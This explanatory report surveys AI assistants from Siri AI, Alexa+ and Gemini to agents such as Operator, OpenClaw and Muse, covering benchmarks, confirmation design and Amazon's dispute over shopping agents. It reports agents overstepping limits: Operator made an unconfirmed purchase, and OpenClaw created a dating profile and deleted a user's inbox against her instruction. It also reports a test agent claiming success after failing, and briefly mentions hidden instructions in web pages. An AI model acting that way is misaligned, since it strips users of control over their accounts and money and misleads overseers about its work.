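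Siri AI delivers most of what Apple showed in 2024, but not dependably. The podcaster podfeet could find no pattern in its failures, and wondered whether Siri had mistaken "a Telegram" for a Western Union telegram. Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, also found Siri AI better than before but still full of inconsistent bugs in November.

For the podcaster podfeet, the new Siri was worse than the old one at simple household commands. The old version had opened podfeet's garage door a few seconds after a spoken command to an Apple Watch. With the new version, the command took 5 to 10 seconds to reach the door, and sometimes Siri didn't register it. But when podfeet called a hotel to change a reservation, the phone displayed the confirmation number from an old email while the call was still ringing. Google had aimed to provide this kind of help with Google Now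 in 2012.

None of this amounts to a success rate. David Pogue, who had praised Siri's handling of context in 2011, came closest by trying 125 requests. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that the results impressed Pogue. But Pogue, an experienced reviewer, chose the requests, and most iPhone owners have spent years learning not to ask Siri for much. Christoffel had used it for little besides reminders, timers, music and messages in the car. Moren thinks persuading such people to try more difficult requests may be Apple's biggest challenge.

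Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, considers Siri AI's models far behind the best and would replace ChatGPT with it only for simple questions. He argues that its advantage is that Apple built it into the phone, where it can use personal information and apps that no rival can reach in the same way. Humane and Rabbit lacked this access, and European regulators are trying to make Apple share it.

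### Who can use Siri AI

Many of Apple's customers can't use Siri AI:

- **Devices.** It needs an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 16 or something newer, an iPad or Mac with at least an M1 chip, or one of a few other recent products. The more expressive voices and improved dictation need a more powerful device still, such as an iPhone 17 Pro, so the iPhone 16 buyers in the lawsuit don't get them.
- **Languages.** It understood only English at release. Apple added more languages on 26 October, and Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* lists the five it had planned.
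- **Regions.** Apple launched it without support for iPhones, iPads or watches in the European Union, and without any support in China, where it was still seeking approval.
- **Usage.** Some features rely on large models on Apple's servers, and 9to5Mac reports that Apple limits how much people can use them. Most paid iCloud+ storage plans raise the limit.

Apple blames the European gap on the Digital Markets Act, a law that requires the largest technology companies to open parts of their systems to competitors. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) says that regulators rejected every solution the company proposed for supporting other assistants safely. But Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, said Apple was "simply unable" to develop solutions that met European privacy and security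 standards.

A company could do harm with an assistant that can read a person's messages, so Apple has reason to be careful about which companies get that access. But Apple also profits if Siri is the only assistant that has it. Europeans can use Siri AI on a Mac, which the relevant part of the law doesn't cover, so the obstacle is the terms on which Apple must share access, not a ban on the assistant itself.

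### App Intents

Siri AI acts inside other companies' apps through App Intents, a programming framework that Apple introduced in 2022. Gadget Hacks explains that developers use it to declare which actions their app can perform, so that Siri can carry them out. If a user asks for a ride to the airport, Siri can start the booking without leaving the user to finish it in the app.

In a hypothetical app for managing business contacts, the developer declares an action called AddTag, which takes a contact and a tag, and tells the system which contacts and tags the app contains. When the user says "mark Ana as a supplier", the model chooses AddTag and fills in Ana and "supplier", and the app makes the change. Alexa's skills used the same structure, with the action called an intent and the details called slots. But a language model can connect "mark", "label" or "put Ana down as" to the action, so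 the developer no longer has to guess how people will phrase the request. Someone still has to write each action, though. If the app has no action for merging two contacts, Siri can't merge them, even if the model interprets the request correctly.

Apple initially simplified its task by defining a limited set of common actions, called schemas, that its models could use. An app whose functions matched a schema could connect to Siri fairly easily, but functions that matched none were a problem. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a post on Apple's forum, the developer zulfishah asked whether actions such as adding a tag to a contact would work with the new Siri, since no schema seemed to fit. An Apple employee suggested waiting for the videos from the June conference.

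On 3 November 2026, Apple opened a preview that lets any app offer its own actions to Siri AI. It also supports skills that combine several steps (Levytam, *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*, 2026). Developers can test these internally but can't submit them to the App Store until spring 2027. Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) also reports restrictions in the European Union, daily limits, and future charges for heavier use. Siri's control over Apple's own apps is limited too, though AppleInsider expects it to increase around spring 2027 (*Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027*, 2026).

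Developers may hesitate for commercial reasons. When Siri books a ride, the customer never opens the ride company's app, so the company loses a chance to show offers or sell something else. Gadget Hacks reported before the June conference that developers wanted to know what they were agreeing to commercially. Amazon's skills had attracted tens of thousands of developers but few regular users, whereas Apple's customers already use the apps and Apple has to persuade the developers.

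### Alexa+

Amazon had started earlier. On 20 September 2023 David Limp, its outgoing head of devices, chatted on stage with a new version of Alexa about football and had it write an invitation to his friends. Reporters noticed some awkward pauses. Amazon said that American customers could soon try a free preview, but in June 2024 former employees told Fortune that the new Alexa was far from ready. They blamed a shortage of suitable data and chips, among other things. Amazon said their information was out of date.

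Limp's successor, Panos Panay, launched the product as Alexa+ on 26 February 2025. It cost $19.99 a month but was free for members of Amazon's Prime shopping programme, which cost $14.99 a month, so hardly anyone had a reason to buy Alexa+ separately. Amazon had failed to make money from Alexa through voice shopping, but it could now use the assistant to keep people subscribed to Prime.

When Apple announced its own delay the following month, Amazon had announced its upgraded assistant but not released it, as CNBC pointed out in a passage quoted by Wisconsin School of Business' *Siri's Growing Pains*. Amazon began giving some customers early access at the end of March. The Washington Post reported that several functions Panay had shown, including ordering takeaway through Grubhub in conversation, would not be ready by then.

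Amazon then expanded access slowly. Chief executive Andy Jassy said Alexa+ had more than 100,000 users at the beginning of May 2025, and it passed a million in June. Amazon opened it to everyone in the United States on 4 February 2026, more than 28 months after Limp's demonstration, and extended it to Germany and Japan later that year. The slow release was probably wise, because a fault that affects one household in a thousand is far more embarrassing with tens of millions of users than with 100,000. Expansion was easier because, by Amazon's own count, 97% of the Alexa devices it had sold could run the new version, so it did not need to sell people new hardware.

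In early 2026 Amazon said that people with Alexa+ had two to three times as many conversations with it as with the old Alexa, bought three times as much through it and used it for recipes five times as often. These increases suggest that people will ask for more when an assistant understands more. However, the figures come from the company, and many of the users had volunteered for early access. A threefold rise in voice shopping could also be small in absolute terms, since few owners of the old Alexa had shopped by voice. And the number of conversations doesn't show how often the assistant succeeded, because users also talk to it more when they have to correct its mistakes.

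Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews household technology for The Verge, wrote in December 2025 that Alexa+ had not reliably run her coffee machine since she upgraded, and had given a different reason almost every time it failed. The old Alexa had run the same routine without trouble. Other customers complained online that the new assistant took longer to turn on the lights and then talked too much. The complaints grew when Amazon began upgrading Prime members automatically.

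Amazon answered that only a low single-digit percentage of customers had gone back to the old Alexa, which they could do by telling the device to exit Alexa+. This suggests that most people were not badly dissatisfied, but it doesn't measure how reliably Alexa+ turns on a light. People also rarely change a default, as shown by the owners who never looked at their voice recordings, and some customers might have put up with a slower timer because they liked the conversation. Testing whether Alexa+ was slower or less reliable would require giving both versions the same everyday commands in the same homes and comparing their failures and response times.

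### From Google Assistant to Gemini

Google had the best models of the three companies but still had trouble. It decided to replace Google Assistant with Gemini, its name for both its language models and its chatbot, instead of keeping the old name and changing the underlying model.

| Date | What Google promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | "Assistant with Bard", combining Assistant with its chatbot, within a few months | Google dropped the name and released the Gemini app in February 2024 |
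| March 2025 | Assistant would disappear from most phones later that year | In December 2025 Google extended the change into 2026 |
| August 2025 | Gemini on smart speakers and displays, with early access from October | Early access began in the United States in late October |

The Gemini app, which people could choose as their phone's assistant in February 2024, was much better at conversation than Google Assistant and could draft an email or answer questions about a photo. But it did not support every Assistant feature, and it relied on the older system for some familiar jobs, such as controlling lights. Google added the missing functions over the following year. When it postponed Assistant's retirement, it said it wanted to make the transition seamless, which suggests that some users would still have lost something they relied on.

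While Google prepared the replacement, owners of its speakers complained that the existing Assistant was getting worse. In July 2025 Anish Kattukaran, who ran the Google Home product, apologised publicly for its unreliability and promised improvements. He didn't say that work on Gemini had caused the decline, but any company replacing an assistant has to keep both the old and the new one running for years, and engineers usually prefer to work on the new one.

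Gemini for Home, the version for speakers and displays, can take several commands in one sentence and handle exceptions, such as turning off every light except the one in the bedroom. Unlike the old Assistant, it can also describe what a household's security cameras have recorded, if the owner pays for a subscription. When Ryan Whitwam of Ars Technica tried this feature in late 2025, it reported that a deer had briefly entered the family room, but the animal was a dog.

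## 2025 to 2026: assistants that act on websites, apps and accounts

Siri AI, Alexa+ and Gemini act mainly through services whose developers have agreed to connect to them. In 2025 several companies began offering assistants that used ordinary websites as a person does, by looking at the page, clicking and typing. Rabbit had promised something similar for the R1 a year earlier. These assistants need no agreement with the shop or restaurant, so they can attempt far more errands, but some shops have tried to block them.

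### How a model operates a screen

These assistants use the tool-call loop with a few simple tools, such as click, type, scroll and go back. At each step, the model receives the current state of the screen and chooses one action.

*Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of giving the model the screen. A screenshot contains everything a person would see, including icons and layout, but the model has to work out where to click. The alternative is a structured text list of buttons, fields and labels, which apps also supply to screen readers for blind people. The list takes less computing power to process and lets the model pick an element by name, but developers often leave elements out, and the list can include things that are not visible.

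Suppose a user wants a table for two on Friday at seven. If the assistant has a connection to a booking service, it can send one tool call with the restaurant, day, time and party size, and get back a confirmation or an error. On the restaurant's website, the same booking might take a dozen steps. The model has to close the cookie notice, open the calendar, find the right Friday, choose a time, fill in a name and phone number, and work out from the last page whether the booking went through. Each step takes a few seconds and adds a chance of error. A pop-up or a redesigned page can also confuse the model, but wouldn't affect the tool call. Most restaurants have a website, though, and few will ever build a connection for every assistant.

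### Operator and its rivals

In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, initially for developers. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, for American subscribers who paid $200 a month. Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers, so it could reach an account only if the user signed in there. OpenAI suggested using it to order groceries, fill in forms and book restaurants. Users had to take over to enter passwords and card details. OpenAI said Operator would ask before placing an order or sending an email.

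Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post tested Operator that February by asking it to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen without asking him, for $31 including fees. OpenAI admitted that a safeguard had failed. In the company's tests, Operator had asked for confirmation before about 92% of the risky actions that required it.

ChatGPT agent replaced Operator in the summer of 2025. It combined Operator's browser with OpenAI's research tool and could read a user's email and calendar if the user connected them. A reviewer for The Verge compared it to an intern on the first day, very slow but eventually able to get the job done.

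Other companies put the agent in the user's own browser. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, released its Comet browser in July 2025, OpenAI released Atlas that October, and Google added a similar agent to Chrome in January 2026. These agents can use any site where the user is already signed in. The user does not have to sign in again on a remote computer, but one misunderstood request can affect an open bank account or work mailbox.

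### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the assistant that attracted the most attention in early 2026, came from a single Austrian programmer, Peter Steinberger, who published the first version in November 2025. It is free software that runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a language model such as Claude or GPT. According to Fortune (2026), people use it mainly through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

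OpenClaw can work without a new request each time. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* explains that it runs in the background and checks at regular intervals for something to do. It can read files, send email, run commands and operate the browser while its owner is asleep. For example, a user could tell it once to watch for a plumber's reply and accept any appointment after five o'clock, and OpenClaw would answer when the email came.

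OpenClaw also has skills, which are written instructions for particular jobs. According to All Things Open, users can write a skill, install one someone else has shared, or describe what they want and have the agent write it. Developers of Alexa skills had to list the requests each skill would accept, but an OpenClaw skill only has to describe the task well enough for a language model to follow.

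One early user, a developer, said that an OpenClaw agent had negotiated thousands of dollars off the price of a car by email overnight. Another, the computer science student Jack Luo, found that his agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches, although he had not explicitly told it to. He said the profile did not represent him authentically. These stories don't show how often OpenClaw succeeds, and people are much more likely to post about a striking result than an ordinary failure.

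The software's broad access makes it both useful and risky. One of its maintainers warned that it was "far too dangerous" for anyone who didn't know how to run a command line. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted its use in state agencies and banks, although several local governments were trying to build an industry around it.

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenClaw would remain an open-source project in a foundation, with OpenAI's support. Volunteers still run it, and Osawa and Drew, in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, describe how hard it is to turn a hacker project into something companies can rely on. Version 2.0, released that August, was easier to install, but The Register found that it did not encrypt stored passwords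 and left the feature that isolates untrusted code off by default. The release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) list full backups among the additions, which are useful because OpenClaw can delete its owner's files.

### Tests on phones and computers

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues published DailyDroid, a test of everyday phone tasks. It has an easy, a medium and a hard task for each of 25 Android apps, including Calendar, Spotify, Maps and Reddit. An agent program tried all 75 tasks with two OpenAI models, first with only the text behind the screen and then with screenshots as well, for a total of 300 runs of up to ten steps each.

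| Model | Tasks completed with text only | Tasks completed with text and screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 of 75 (27%) | 24 of 75 (32%) |
| o4-mini | 22 of 75 (29%) | 25 of 75 (33%) |

With screenshots, three or four more of the 75 tasks succeeded, too few to establish a real advantage. Screenshots also raised GPT-4o's average cost per successful task from about 9 cents to $2.46. That would have paid for nearly a million tokens at the time, far more than half a dozen screenshots normally require, so the program probably sent them inefficiently.

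Only 27 of the 300 runs failed because the model had the information it needed but chose the wrong action. In about a third of all runs, the agent could not obtain the list of elements on the screen. It might have a picture of Instagram, for example, but no labelled button to press. Agents such as Operator can click on a position in the picture, so missing labels affect them less.

The model also failed at simple tasks. When asked to set a 25-minute timer, it consistently pressed 5 before 2. When asked to email photos, it often did everything except press send. The program sometimes reported success after such failures, so the researchers had to check every run by hand. Successful runs took between two and four minutes on average, whereas a direct call to the phone's clock would set a timer almost instantly.

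OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and o4-mini in 2025, so DailyDroid's success rates are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. Scores on OSWorld, a test of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, show how fast the models improved. People who had not seen the tasks before completed 72.4% of them. Anthropic's first model that could operate a computer scored 14.9% in October 2024, and the model behind Operator scored 38.1% three months later. In March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on a corrected version of the test, slightly above the human score.

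A score of 75% still means that the agent fails one task in four. OSWorld runs on prepared computers, where websites don't block the agent and app layouts don't change from one day to the next. DailyDroid, by contrast, used real consumer apps. A more capable model will choose better actions, but it can't press a button that the surrounding program gives it no way to reach.

### Right once and right every time

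Someone who lets an assistant repeat an errand every week after it works once is assuming that one success predicts the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Humanity's First Exam* with questions most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group are close variants that test the same ability, with changes such as different names or a rearranged picture. The researchers ran each model six times on every question and calculated two main scores from the results. The ordinary score is the chance of a right answer on a single try. The other is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

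The five best models scored 96 to 98% on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%, with scores ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The models did much better because their errors clustered in a few questions.

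Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. If an assistant always misreads a certain shop's delivery calendar, the user will probably find out in the first week and can stop using it for that shop. If it misreads the calendar one week in 20, the user may have stopped checking by the time the food arrives on the wrong day. Trying again or comparing several answers can catch occasional errors, but not errors that the assistant makes every time.

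An assistant that orders a household's groceries every week and gets 97% of the orders right will get one or two wrong over a year. A person who checks the basket before paying can correct those in a few seconds. If nobody checks, the household won't discover the mistake until the groceries arrive. The same error rate therefore does much more harm on unattended errands.

The models answered single questions without tools, so the exam didn't test whether they could carry out errands. The researchers also deliberately kept questions that some model had already failed. Individual volunteers, given one attempt at one question from each group, answered 91% correctly. They did best on pictures and worst on logic and arithmetic, whereas mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, most often misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Giving a model more time to reason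 helped far less with pictures than with text. An agent that works from screenshots depends on visual perception, although a web page is usually tidier than a photograph of a bunch of keys.

### Access to mail and money

A user can stop a voice assistant that plays the wrong song, but mistakes with email and purchases are harder to undo. Nobody can reliably recall an email after the recipient has read it, and the user has to at least go to the trouble of returning a wrong purchase. An assistant that can read its owner's email could also get into many of their other accounts, because most websites let people reset a forgotten password by email.

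Eric Horvitz's rule for when to act or ask sets a very high threshold for making purchases without asking. Suppose an assistant can book a nonrefundable $400 flight, and checking the date with the user first takes time the user values at 25 cents. Skipping the check saves 25 cents per booking but loses $400 whenever the assistant books the wrong date. The assistant should therefore ask unless it gets fewer than one booking in 1,600 wrong, a far lower error rate than any in the tests above.

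An agent could lose an instruction to ask before acting. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how she had told OpenClaw to check with her before acting on her email, but it started deleting her inbox anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. It had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the program had to summarise its earlier input to make room, and the summary left out her instruction.

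A safer design puts the check in a separate program, where the model can't forget or override it. Meta (2026) announced such a design in September for Muse, a personal assistant agent for the general public that can use a browser, fill in forms, send email and negotiate. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual computer, alongside a second agent called Sentinel. Meta says nothing Muse does can reach the internet without Sentinel's approval, and that Sentinel asks the user when necessary. Muse shows the user everything it has done and plans to do. Meta published no success rate for Muse's errands.

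The four assistants need different permissions:

| Assistant | Where it works | What it can reach | When it should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Browser on OpenAI's servers | Sites where the user signs in through that browser | Before orders and emails |
| ChatGPT agent | Virtual computer on OpenAI's servers | The same, plus any email, calendar or files the user connects | Before actions with real consequences |
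| OpenClaw | The user's own computer | Potentially everything on the computer, plus connected accounts | Depends on the user's settings |
| Muse | Virtual computer on Meta's servers | Accounts the user connects, with separate permission to read and send email | Before sensitive actions, such as emails and purchases |

Web pages and emails can also contain hidden instructions that a model mistakes for its user's, so these checks protect against manipulation as well as ordinary errors.

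A user who has to approve 20 steps might as well do the errand themselves, and after tapping "yes" 19 times is unlikely to read the last question carefully. The most useful confirmation comes once, just before the step that is hard to undo, and gives the details the user needs to judge it. Fowler's assistant would probably have stopped the order if it had asked, "Buy 12 eggs for $31, including delivery?"

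A spending limit protects users who don't read the question. It works best when the payment company enforces it, because the company can decline any order above the limit, whatever the model does. Sellers using Pattie Maes's Kasbah agents in the 1990s set a similar limit, a minimum price. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a shopper sign a digital mandate in advance, for instance to buy concert tickets when they go on sale, but only below a certain price. A $20 limit would have blocked the purchase of the $31 eggs, but it would not have stopped an assistant from buying the wrong eggs for $19.

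Muse can pay through Stripe's Link service, which creates a single-use card number so that neither the shop nor Muse sees the real one. Link also offers free returns and covers lost or damaged goods on eligible purchases. This lowers the cost of a mistake, so Muse needs to check with the user less often. Meta did not mention a spending limit in its launch announcement.

### Whom a shopping agent serves

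Amazon had been in a legal dispute over shopping agents for almost a year before Muse appeared. The public dispute began in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity because Comet was shopping on Amazon.com for its users, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should have the same rights as the customer, and accused Amazon of wanting to protect its advertising.

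Amazon won a temporary ban on Perplexity's AI shopping agent in March 2026, but a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, overturned it on 4 August. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). They reasoned that the agent's user, not Perplexity, accesses the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*). In September it left the ruling in place.

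The ruling decided only whether the ban should apply while the case continued, and it did not oblige Amazon to allow agents on its site. Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September, less than two weeks after its launch. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse and Meta had refused. Muse's users now got a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had accepted as Amazon customers. The next day, Amazon filed a new complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law instead of hacking law.

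Amazon's general argument is that an outside company that offers to buy from a business should do so openly and respect the business's decision about whether to take part. Its spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and to online travel agencies. Amazon also made more specific complaints:

- Muse does not identify itself when it visits the store.
- It appears to capture and store customers' login details.
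- It collects data from their accounts.
- It bypasses the personalised parts of the store, so customers may get suggestions that ignore what they have bought before.

Meta did not respond to reporters' questions about the block. In its launch announcement, it had partly addressed the second complaint by saying that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them. This doesn't contradict Amazon, because Meta's system still stores the passwords. The first complaint seems the strongest, because a shop has good reasons to want to know whether a visitor is a person or a program, and an agent could identify itself without becoming less useful to the customer.

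Amazon has not always followed its own principle. In January 2026, small retailers complained that its Buy for Me feature, which buys from other companies' websites, had listed their products without asking them. Amazon answered that they could opt out.

Amazon also has its own assistant to promote. At the end of October, it said that more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping in the previous 12 months, and that American users spent 50% more per order than other customers (Constantin (2026), *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). The first figure includes anyone who used the assistant during the year, even to ask a single question, and doesn't show how many people let it buy something. The second doesn't show that the assistant increased spending, because people placing large orders may have more questions. Amazon's old estimates of what an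 Echo was worth had the same weakness.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that few customers shopped through outside agents yet because the experience was "still not great". He expected Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent people used at Amazon, since it already had their purchase history, address and payment details. He may be right on both points, but Amazon had made the experience worse by blocking Muse. Meta says shopping is already Muse's most common use.

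Neither company is a neutral adviser. Amazon earns money from sales and from advertisements in its store, and an outside agent can skip the advertisements. Its advertising revenue grew more slowly than analysts expected that quarter, although Jassy said outside agents were not the reason. Meta earns most of its money from advertising. It has promised not to share Muse conversations or the data on a user's virtual computer with its advertising systems, but this does not rule out other ways of making money from what people buy.

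App companies in China have also resisted agents. Zhang and colleagues describe how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, put an assistant that could operate other companies' apps on a prototype phone. Several widely used apps quickly restricted it, and ByteDance had to scale it back amid concerns about security and privacy.

For customers, the immediate effect is an incomplete search. Suppose a printer cartridge costs $27 at an office supply shop and $32 on Amazon. Amazon has little reason to have Alexa for Shopping send the customer to the other shop. If the prices are reversed, Muse may pay $5 too much because it can't check Amazon. Either agent may follow its instructions perfectly and still miss the best price.
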